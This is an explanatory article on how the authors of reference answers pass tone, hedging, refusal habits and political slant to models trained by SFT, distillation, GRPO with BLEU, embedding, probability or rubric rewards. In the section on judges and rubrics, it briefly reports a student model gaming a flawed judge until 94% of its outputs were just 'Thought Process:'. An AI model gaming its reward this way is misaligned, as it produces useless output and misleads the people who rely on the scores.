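# How the author of reference answers passes its values to models trained to imitate them

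## What are reference answers, and who writes them?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. At that point it can continue almost any passage but often fails to answer a plain question. A second phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training uses examples that pair a question or instruction with an existing answer, called the reference answer. Developers train the model to reproduce the words of the reference answer or reward it for writing something close to them.

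The author of a reference answer can be a person, another model, or a group that includes both. Authors differ in what they know and in their habits. Some are chatty, some hedge often, and some decline questions that others would answer. A model trained to imitate an author's answers may pick up these habits along with the knowledge, and how it does so depends on how training uses the reference answers.

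### Three ways to use a reference answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to train a model to imitate reference answers. It goes through the reference answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and measures the probability the model assigned to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the whole answer, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Suppose a reference answer reads "It was probably built in 1890", and the model assigned "probably" and "1890" a probability of 1% each. Each adds 4.6 to the loss, so SFT gives equal weight to the year, which is a fact, and to "probably", which is a habit of the author's.

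Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, it is SFT on answers written by a model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the student's developer sends the teacher a list of questions, collects its written answers, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. This works even when the teacher is a commercial product whose internals only the company can see.

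The other form of distillation, which made the idea famous, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean applied it to image and speech classifiers in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that even the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are useful. A network that classifies a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the network will treat new pictures. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. When the teacher is a language model, the student can match its probabilities for every possible next token at each position in the text.

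In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answer and the teacher model only scores each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the score compares the probabilities the two models give to the token the student produced. Other versions compare the probabilities of many possible tokens. In the common version, if the student gave "probably" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the log of the ratio is 2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that spot. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out that in the standard setup, the teacher scores each token without any information about how the episode ends. On-policy distillation has no written reference answer, but the teacher's preferences about wording still reach the student through the scores.

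The third use is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answer, and a scoring rule compares it with the reference. The score, called a reference-based reward, is higher for closer answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the scoring rule. BLEU is an old machine translation metric that counts the runs of words two texts share. The model never has to reproduce the reference during this training, and the reference's author influences it only through the score.

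A common way to turn the reward into an adjustment is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers get rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.25, and the adjusted scores are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training then makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, an answer is judged only against other answers to the same question. When every answer in a group receives the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from them. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a technical report on the company's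 training system, lists such groups among the data to discard.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the whole answer's score, so training can reinforce habits that had nothing to do with the reward. If the best answer in the group happens to open with an apology, the apology becomes more likely too. But GRPO can only reinforce what the student already writes occasionally, while SFT can teach it an author's favorite phrase that it would never have produced on its own.

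Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before DPO training. The preferred answer serves much like a reference answer, except that only the differences between the two answers affect training. If the preferred answer is usually the one with bullet points, the model will write more bullet points.

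### Who the authors are

The best-documented case is *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning a raw model into an assistant. Its SFT collection holds about 939,000 examples, and the team published where they came from. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant dataset, and expert workers wrote No Robots. FLAN v2 is a large compilation of classical language-processing tasks. The team kept only the GPT-4 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. For skills that these sources covered poorly, the team had GPT-4o write solutions to mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs. The team also wrote the answers to two dozen questions by hand.

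*Tulu 3* generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. If the answer came from a weaker model, or if there was none, GPT-4o wrote a new one. *Tulu 3* also deleted answers that contained information about models or their developers, which removes the author's name but not the author's tone, caution or opinions.

GPT-4o also rated answers for the DPO stage. Four models picked at random from a pool answered each question, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one. A student model trained on such preference pairs is exposed to GPT-4o's preferences as well as the style of the models that wrote the answers.

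Chang and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 examples from the *Tulu 3* collection for their experiments with reference-based rewards. It came from five sources:

| Source | Who wrote the answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | existing language-processing datasets | 13,706 |
| No Robots | expert workers | 7,403 |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 1,479 |
| Persona IF | GPT-4o | 13,706 |
| WildChat | GPT-4 | 13,706 |

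By their count, people wrote 45.2% of these references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The first three rows add up to the human share. If those rows are the human-written ones, about 61% of the answers counted as human-written come from FLAN v2, a compilation of task datasets, and far fewer come from people trying to write a good reply to a user.

The author is hard to identify in a case like this. The *Tulu 3* team chose datasets for their diversity, the skills they would teach and their licences. Chang and colleagues then kept five of the eighteen sources, dropped answers that were very short, very long or not in English, and tried to balance what was left. Each step was sensible, but nobody looked at the whole and decided how cautious or left-leaning it should be. The five sources also exclude the datasets that the *Tulu 3* team had assembled to teach refusals, so any refusals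 in the pool are there more or less by accident.

The 45.2% figure describes the whole pool, but the main training runs used only a tenth of it, the 5,000 questions on which the untrained model's answers overlapped least with the references. The mix of authors in that tenth could be quite different.

Replacing the author, by contrast, is cheap. Chang and colleagues also collected new references for the same 50,000 questions from five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for about $352 in total. Paying people to write 50,000 answers would cost far more, which is one reason so many references now come from models. Human authors have leanings too, but those are a separate subject.

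### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving an equation or recalling a date. A disposition is a stable tendency in how it answers. Four dispositions matter here, and a model's answer to a single question can show all of them, for example when someone asks whether their town should ban wood stoves.

- Tone, together with length and formatting: "Great question! Let's break this down into five key points."
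- Hedging, meaning words that signal doubt: "A ban would probably cut winter smoke, but I'm not sure by how much."
- Refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't take a position on local policy."
- Political slant: "Yes. Clean air matters more than a few homeowners' taste for an open fire."

Four authors who know exactly the same facts about wood smoke could have written these.

Training data can change a model's capabilities and dispositions separately, at least to a degree. In one set of SFT experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* removed parts of the training data. Without the safety data, the average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the grade-school mathematics score hardly changed (76.2 to 76.9). Removing the mathematics data lowered the mathematics score to 64.1 and left the safety score nearly the same, at 93.5. These experiments removed questions along with answers,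 so they can't separate the author's influence from the topic's. But they show that a disposition can depend on a fairly small and identifiable part of the data.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on answers that people had collected from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31.

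The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time before training. After training on the largest amount of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% with the smallest amount of imitation data in that comparison. The students also produced less toxic text, which Gudibande and colleagues think is because they learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. All of these changes came from SFT on ChatGPT's text, without any reward.

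Imitation can pass on skill as well as style. In the same study, training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. In *Tulu 3*, model-written solutions also taught mathematics. The students in the first study were very small by current standards, so its results may not generalize. A safer reading is that the students picked up style from whatever data they were given, but needed data aimed at a skill to learn it.

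### Why one answer carries more than one answer's worth

A reference answer responds to one question, but its wording is evidence of how its author would treat many others. An author who declines to take a position on wood stoves will probably decline to take one on rent control too. Training changes weights that the model uses for every question, so training it to imitate that one refusal can shift its answers on topics the references don't cover.

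In an early example of this kind of spread, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits used to train a student model to match its teacher. After they corrected a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it correctly identified 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The teacher's probabilities on images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. That student learned from full probabilities, and written answers contain much less information per example, so we can't assume the result holds for text. But it shows that leaving a topic out of the reference answers doesn't guarantee that the student won't learn the author's treatment of it.

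Collecting more answers from the same source does not remove the source's bias. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) studied students that directly match a teacher with a systematic bias. They proved that, for one broad class of statistical estimators, the student's error stays above a fixed level however large the sample grows. The error remains because more data brings the student closer to the biased teacher. That reason is fairly general, although their experiments used synthetic data and images and did not include language models.

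Their theory measures the teacher's error against a true answer, but dispositions mostly lack one. Nobody can look up the correct amount of hedging or the correct view of wood stoves. A student also has tendencies from its earlier training, so if student and author are both cautious, that alone is little evidence that the student learned caution from the author. A matched-author comparison is a cleaner test. It trains copies of one student on the same questions, with references from different authors, and checks whether the copies differ.

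## What does a reward for closeness to a reference pay for?

A reference-based reward gives the student only a score, so training does not favor either of two answers that score the same. An author can therefore pass on a disposition this way only if the formula tends to give higher scores to answers that show it. A formula that counts shared words favors different dispositions than one that compares meanings, so which dispositions the student learns depends heavily on the formula.

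The papers that introduced these rewards mostly measured whether students got better at answering questions. Hardly any checked whether students also took on the author's caution or opinions, so the formulas' implications for dispositions are largely untested.

### Shared words

BLEU, the translation metric that Chang and colleagues turned into a reward, looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length n it computes a precision pₙ, the fraction of the runs in the student's answer that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The score is

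BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

With the usual equal weights, the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the student's answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the lengths of the answer and the reference. Without it, an answer of two well-chosen words could get a perfect score.

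This small example uses only single words and pairs of words. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe for them, and the reference is "it is probably safe but ask your doctor".

| Student's answer | Matching words | Matching pairs | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is probably safe but see your doctor | 7/8 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.79 |
| it is safe but ask your doctor | 7/7 | 5/6 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
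| it is probably not safe but ask your doctor | 8/9 | 6/8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| it is safe so you can take it | 3/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.23 |
| it should be fine but check with a doctor | 3/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |

The score in the top row is √(7/8 × 5/7) = 0.79. "It is safe so you can take it" scores √(3/8 × 1/7) = 0.23, although both answers call the medicine safe. Most of the difference comes from the hedge and the advice to see a doctor, which are the author's habits. But the score doesn't reliably track those habits. Dropping "probably" lowers the score as much as replacing "ask" with "see". The last answer is as cautious as the reference but scores zero because it shares no pair of words with it. The answer that reverses the verdict scores highest, because adding "not" breaks up only one matching pair.

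These accidents matter less in longer answers, where each word has less effect on the score. Full BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words, lowers the top answer's score to 0.59. It lowers the score of "it is safe so you can take it" to zero unless the software smooths the counts, as Chang and colleagues' software did.

Word overlap should best detect dispositions that are always expressed in the same words. Refusals are the clearest case, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is nearly the same sentence whoever writes it. A student that refuses where the author refused will score well, and one that gives a helpful answer will score close to zero. Overlap also detects some hedging, which draws on a small vocabulary. It will mostly miss political slant, which can be expressed in many ways, except where an author has favorite terms, such as "undocumented" rather than "illegal"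 for immigrants.

ROUGE, a related metric from research on summarization, measures recall, the share of the reference's runs of words that appear in the student's answer. A popular version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Adding text never lowers recall, so a student rewarded on recall alone loses reward for leaving out the author's caveats but not for adding its own.

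### Similar meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used one to train a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They measured the similarity s of the student's text and the reference as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The reward was

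R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ was set at roughly the similarity the model had reached after a short round of SFT. With τ = 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.55 gets 0. The rescaling alone has little effect under GRPO, which undoes it by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The cutoff does matter, because all answers below it get the same reward, however far below it they fall.

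This reward leaves the student freer to choose its own words. On headlines, Zhang and colleagues' model shared fewer runs of words with the references than an SFT model did, yet judge models preferred it, with a win rate 16.1% higher. But because the embedding model was multilingual, an answer that mixed languages could still score well, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate reward for keeping to one language. If a score can fail to reflect a switch of language mid-answer, it can probably fail to reflect a chatty tone too.

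A refusal means something very different from an answer, so an embedding should reflect the difference. A single "probably" in a long answer likely changes the score very little. Whether the score reflects political slant depends on the embedding model. An essay for a ban on wood stoves and an essay against it share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a coarse model may place them close together. Zhang and colleagues trained their embedding model on pairs of translated sentences partly because a useful reward has to reflect finer differences than topic.

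BERTScore, which Chang and colleagues also tried as a reward, compares embeddings of individual tokens in their context. A response that says "perhaps" where the reference says "probably" can then get much of the credit for an exact match, so hedging should affect the reward more than it would if each text had a single embedding.

### The probability of the author's words

Some rewards use the student itself as the scorer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the student write out its reasoning and then insert the reference where the student's own answer would go. Their method, VeriFree, uses as its reward the probability the student gives the reference at that point:

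R = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z the student's reasoning, y* the reference and π the student's probability. The reward is higher when the reasoning makes the author's answer more predictable, and it doesn't depend on the student's own final answer. If the author usually tells people to see a doctor, reasoning such as "this could be risky, so I should be careful" will tend to raise the reward, whether or not caution is right in that case.

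VeriFree's training update reinforces the reasoning according to its reward and also raises the probability of the reference itself. The second part is SFT on the author's words, weighted by R. Two earlier methods gave this part full weight regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages bad habits, since it would train a model to answer "6" right after reasoning that concludes "7". Under VeriFree's weighting, the author's words have little direct influence while the student assigns them a low probability, and more as that probability rises. VeriFree is therefore partly direct training on the author's text, and findings about SFT apply to it more closely than to a BLEU reward.

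The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one surprising word can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from the first token. They use the average instead:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

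This gives 0.54 and 0.55. In an eight-word reference, the author's "probably" can then change the reward by at most one eighth, whereas with the product it could change the reward a hundredfold. The choice also affects capability. When Yu and colleagues went back to the product, their model's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

They also subtract a baseline r′, the score the same reference gets when the student skips its reasoning, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The baseline is meant to remove the part of the score that comes from the question and the reference instead of the reasoning. But r′ is the same for every answer to a question, so GRPO would cancel it anyway, except where clipping changes the result. Reasoning that leads toward the author's manner therefore keeps its advantage over reasoning that doesn't.

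Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the student's own answer back into the score. The student writes several solutions s₁ … s_M to a question. The reward for an answer a, given a reference a*, is

ρ(a, a*) = Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ) π(a* | sⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ)

The reward is the average probability of the reference over all the solutions, with more weight on solutions that make the student's answer, a, more likely. Suppose there are two solutions. After one, the student gives its answer a probability of 0.4 and the reference 0.5. After the other, it gives both 0.1. The reward is (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.42.

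Paraphrases can earn credit this way. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference is just "No". The student's 16 answers took 10 different forms, such as "No, quantum physics is not deterministic", and all of them earned some reward. An 8-billion-parameter student trained with this reward on general, non-mathematical questions averaged 52.3 over six benchmarks, four of them mathematical. It averaged 48.4 when trained with VeriFree and 49.5 when trained with a reward for exact matches only.

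Xiao and colleagues proved that the expected value of their reward equals the probability that the student writes the reference exactly. Zhou and colleagues showed the same for VeriFree. Both objectives are therefore highest when the student always produces the author's exact string. This is harmless when the string is "14", but when it is a paragraph of medical advice, the student is also rewarded for matching the author's phrasing and caution.

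Yu and colleagues had people mark eight answers to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones as right or wrong, then tested how well several rewards separated the two. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the average-probability reward scored about 0.90 on the general questions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hand-written rules scored 0.61, and a model trained to check answers scored 0.69. Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the average-probability reward and response length (−0.060 on average).

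Gupta and Joshi add that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. In their reading, VeriFree avoids judge models' problem of approving wrong answers but shares exact matching's problem of rejecting correct ones, and adding equivalent answers to the references helped only slightly. This error systematically favors the author of the references, because a student model that phrases a correct answer differently loses some reward and can regain it by moving toward the author's phrasing.

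Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short factual answers. Yu and colleagues report that VeriFree discards references longer than seven tokens, which leaves little room for tone or opinion. Nobody knows how well the same rewards would track quality when the reference is a page of advice.

### Judges and rubrics

A developer can also have another language model compare the student's answer with the reference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A judge that reads both texts can in principle notice any disposition, including a political slant that the student expresses in completely different words. Whether the disposition affects the score depends on the judge's instructions and preferences. If the judge favors caution more than the reference author did, the student may end up more cautious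 than the references.

Gunjal and colleagues' main method puts an extra step between the author and the student. A strong model reads the reference and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for that one question. A judge then decides which criteria the student's answer meets, and the reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In another version, which did better overall, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating.

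*Compute as Teacher* shows what such criteria can look like. In that work, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) build the reference by having the untrained model merge several of the student's own answers, so the author is roughly the student's earlier self. For a question about mild high blood pressure, their example rubric has five criteria:

- the answer acknowledges the user's symptoms
- it suggests changes in diet and exercise
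- it recommends consulting a healthcare provider
- it avoids a definitive diagnosis
- it uses an empathetic tone

The last three criteria are at least partly dispositions. If the lifestyle advice were essential, the referral important, the diagnosis a pitfall and the other two optional, Gunjal and colleagues' weights would total 3.2, with 1.9 on those three. An answer that gave excellent advice on diet and exercise but met none of the three would score at most 1.3 out of 3.2, or 0.41.

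With a rubric, an author's disposition reaches the student only if the model that writes the rubric states it as an explicit requirement. That model can also add requirements of its own. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that phrasing and format can change the scores a judge gives, so the criteria "recommends consulting a doctor" and "mentions that a doctor could help" may reward different amounts of caution.

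Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge without the reference | 23.9 |
| Judge shown the reference | 31.7 |
| Rubrics written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8 |
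| Rubrics written from the reference | 35.9 |

Access to the reference added 7.8 points for the judge and 3.9 for the rubrics, so the author's answer clearly shaped what the students learned through the reward. We can't tell from this comparison whether they learned medicine or bedside manner, because HealthBench's criteria cover both. Also, gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, which probably inflates the scores of the students trained against it relative to the SFT student's.

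Judges also have weaknesses that students can exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end, 94% of the student's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A habit like that comes from a flaw in the judge and isn't evidence about the author.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Because GRPO compares answers only within their group, tiny differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose a student writes four answers, all correct, and a closeness reward gives them 0.34, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.30. The average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the adjusted scores, called advantages, are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If two answers had been excellent and two terrible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the advantages would have been the same. Training therefore reinforces slightly closer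 phrasing as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

With a right-or-wrong reward, a question drops out of training once every answer in a group is correct, because all the answers get the same reward. Closeness rewards almost never tie exactly, so the question stays in training. As the student masters the facts, the answers in a group increasingly differ only in style, and those differences still produce full-sized updates.

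Many of these differences are accidental, such as "see" versus "ask". They favor different responses on different questions, so their effects should mostly cancel out. An author's habits have a more consistent effect. If the author hedges in most answers, the hedged version of a response will be slightly closer to the reference on most questions, and these small effects add up over training.

Developers can reduce the effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi discuss, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be +0.02 and −0.02, compared with +0.4 and −0.4 for the group with the terrible answers. Yu and colleagues keep the division but skip questions whose rewards vary too little. They did this to stabilize training, and their model scored 2.9 points lower on TheoremQA without it. But their cutoff follows the recent average spread of rewards,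 so if the spread shrinks on all questions because the student now gets most of them right, the cutoff shrinks too and small differences count again.

### When the authors disagree

Many reference sets have several authors. Suppose 70% of the references on some issue take position X and 30% take position Y, and nothing in the question reveals which author wrote the reference. Let q be the probability that the trained student answers X.

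SFT minimizes the average loss −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The best-fitting student takes each position as often as the authors did.

Now suppose the student instead gets a reward of 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The average reward keeps rising until q = 1. A student that copies the authors' proportions earns 0.58 on average, and one that always answers X earns 0.7. The reward therefore removes the minority view, which SFT on the same references preserves.

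VeriFree's reward has the same result, since the average probability of the reference is this same expression. Zhou and colleagues discuss an earlier method that rewards the logarithm of the probability instead. That change brings back the 70/30 split, so the student represents the whole pool rather than only its majority.

With partial credit, the student can end up at a position that no author took. Suppose X and Y have nothing in common, but a vague answer such as "there are good arguments on both sides" scores 0.75 against either. It then averages 0.75, more than the 0.7 for always answering X, so a pool of authors with firm opinions could produce a student that never takes a side.

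These results describe where training would end if it ran long enough. In practice, training often stops earlier or includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A later section covers experiments with mixed opinions.

The outcome changes again if each question comes with several references at once. BLEU credits each run of words up to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference. If one author wrote "it is probably safe" and another "it is certainly safe", either sentence gets full marks. The reward no longer favors the majority's wording, so a student would tend to keep whichever wording it was already more likely to produce. The student can also combine one author's confident opening with another's cautious ending and get credit for both.

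### BLEU as a reward in practice

Chang and colleagues got surprisingly good results with BLEU, given how easily it goes wrong on single sentences. They first tested whether it agrees with people, using 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. With five references per question, each written by a different model, the answer people preferred had the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched people's preference 65.1% of the time.

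The paper compares BLEU with reward models, which learn from large numbers of human judgments to score answers without a reference. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with people 76.7% of the time. For one with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in the section that reports the experiment. BLEU comes close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

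One of their examples suggests why. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and one with wrong figures scored 0.10. Good answers to a factual question tend to share names, numbers and layout, which overlap detects. Overlap did much worse on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different from each other. The test also provides little evidence about refusals, because Chang and colleagues left out the questions that any of the reference models declined to answer.

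Agreement depended on which model wrote the references. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while references by a tiny model with half a billion parameters gave only 60.9%, less than the length rule. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were so long.

They then trained three students with GRPO on the 5,000 questions with low initial overlap, using either BLEU or the smaller reward model as the reward. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of general instructions, with gpt-4.1-mini as the judge:

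| Student | Before training | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

For the largest Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward nearly matched training with a reward model and beat one pass of SFT by 4.6 points. Random rewards only raised the model's score to 35.3, so it did learn something from the references. BLEU's advantage over SFT disappears when SFT gets the same number of training steps, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained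 model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

A smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues is the most useful for showing what authors pass on. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions with a BLEU reward and changed only who had written the references. The original *Tulu 3* answers, written by a mix of humans and models, gave the best result, 45.3. References by OpenAI's o4-mini gave 42.9, by Claude 42.4, by the small Llama-3.1-8B 41.9 and by DeepSeek-V3 41.2. With Gemini's references the model reached only 34.6, hardly better than before training. Changing the reward formula mattered less in the one direct comparison, where BLEU and BERTScore both gave 44.2 with the same five references per question.

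This matched-author comparison with a reference-based reward shows that the author can influence the student even through a score as crude as BLEU. But it measured only the students' benchmark performance, and the results don't simply reflect how good the authors are. An 8-billion-parameter model was almost as useful an author as Claude. Across the five single-model authors, the correlation between a reference's agreement with people and the student's final score was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five authors it could easily be chance. Some of the differences may also come from the judge, if gpt-4.1-mini rates some authors' styles higher than others.

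## Do tone, length and formatting carry over, and how can one tell?

A student can score better after training on an author's references without writing like the author, so score and style need separate measurements. Tone, length and formatting are a good place to start, because authors differ a lot in them and a short program can count words, bullet points and stock phrases. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had twelve models answer questions that people had already answered. The models' answers were about three times as long as the people's on average, and DeepSeek-V3's were 1.6 times as long as Command R+'s.

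It is harder to show that a student got such a habit from its author, because training can make answers longer or chattier for reasons unrelated to who wrote the references.

### Measuring transfer

A matched-author comparison measures an author's influence. In an invented example, author A often opens with a compliment such as "Great question!" and author B rarely does. One copy of the student model trains on A's reference answers, another on B's, and a third on those of a neutral author with unremarkable habits. The three authors and the three trained copies then answer the same new questions.

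| Who answers (invented numbers) | Answers that open with a compliment |
|---|---|
| Author A | 60% |
| Author B | 10% |
| Student before training | 20% |
| Student trained on A | 50% |
| Student trained on B | 25% |
| Student trained on the neutral author | 30% |

Transfer is the difference between the two students divided by the difference between their authors:

transfer = (student of A − student of B) / (author A − author B) = (50 − 25) / (60 − 10) = 0.5

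A transfer of 0 means the choice of reference author made no difference, and 1 means the students differed as much as their authors did. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) uses only the numerator, the difference between the two students. Dividing by the authors' difference allows comparison between traits with different units, such as words and percentages.

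Comparing each student with both the untrained student and the neutral author's student helps separate the author's influence from the effect of training itself. A's student gained 30 points in compliments over the untrained student, but the neutral author's student also gained 10, so training adds some compliments whoever the author is. Even B's student gained 5, although B gives fewer compliments than the untrained student. Compared with the neutral author, A added 20 points and B removed 5, which the single figure of 0.5 doesn't show.

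The student can serve as a neutral author, because a copy trained on the student's own earlier answers goes through the same procedure without being exposed to another author's habits.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used stricter controls for students trained to match a teacher's probabilities. One control was a model trained without the teacher, from the same starting point but with the data in a different order. The other was a student trained to match equal probabilities for every possible answer, so it went through distillation but learned nothing about the teacher. They counted transfer only if the real student resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did.

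By that standard, transfer was often small or absent, and the students of the uninformative teacher frequently had the best accuracy. Where transfer was clear, students took on the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. This may be partly because any decent model already agrees with the teacher where the teacher is right. The models were image and sound classifiers or tiny language models, so the effect sizes may not hold for chatbots. But the results show that a student can improve under a teacher without becoming more like it.

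Authors can also differ in how often they are right, and this could change their students' behavior in ways that look like a difference in style. To avoid this, *Imprinting* (2026) uses three teachers made from one model and keeps only the questions that all three answered correctly.

### A habit that the references did not teach

The controls matter because a student model can pick up a habit during training that is rare in the references. After Chang and colleagues trained Qwen models with a BLEU reward, the one with 3 billion parameters began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the one with 7 billion began 27.1% that way. Both had rarely done so before training, and the phrase appears in fewer than 1% of the references.

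Other results also suggest that the reference authors were not the source of the phrase. Llama models rarely used it, whatever the training method. When Chang and colleagues replaced BLEU with a reward model, which doesn't use reference answers, the smaller Qwen model opened 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!" instead, and the larger one 35.2%.

Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's pretraining that was too weak to notice in the untrained model. GRPO rewards each answer as a whole, so it could easily do this if answers that open with "Certainly!" also tend to follow the instruction. Other assistants have had the same habit. In July 2024, Anthropic explicitly instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to start with "Certainly".

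The SFT students are a milder example. They began 20–25% of their answers with "To", as in "To address your query", but the untrained models did so about as often. Without that comparison, a reader might mistake the habit for the authors' style.

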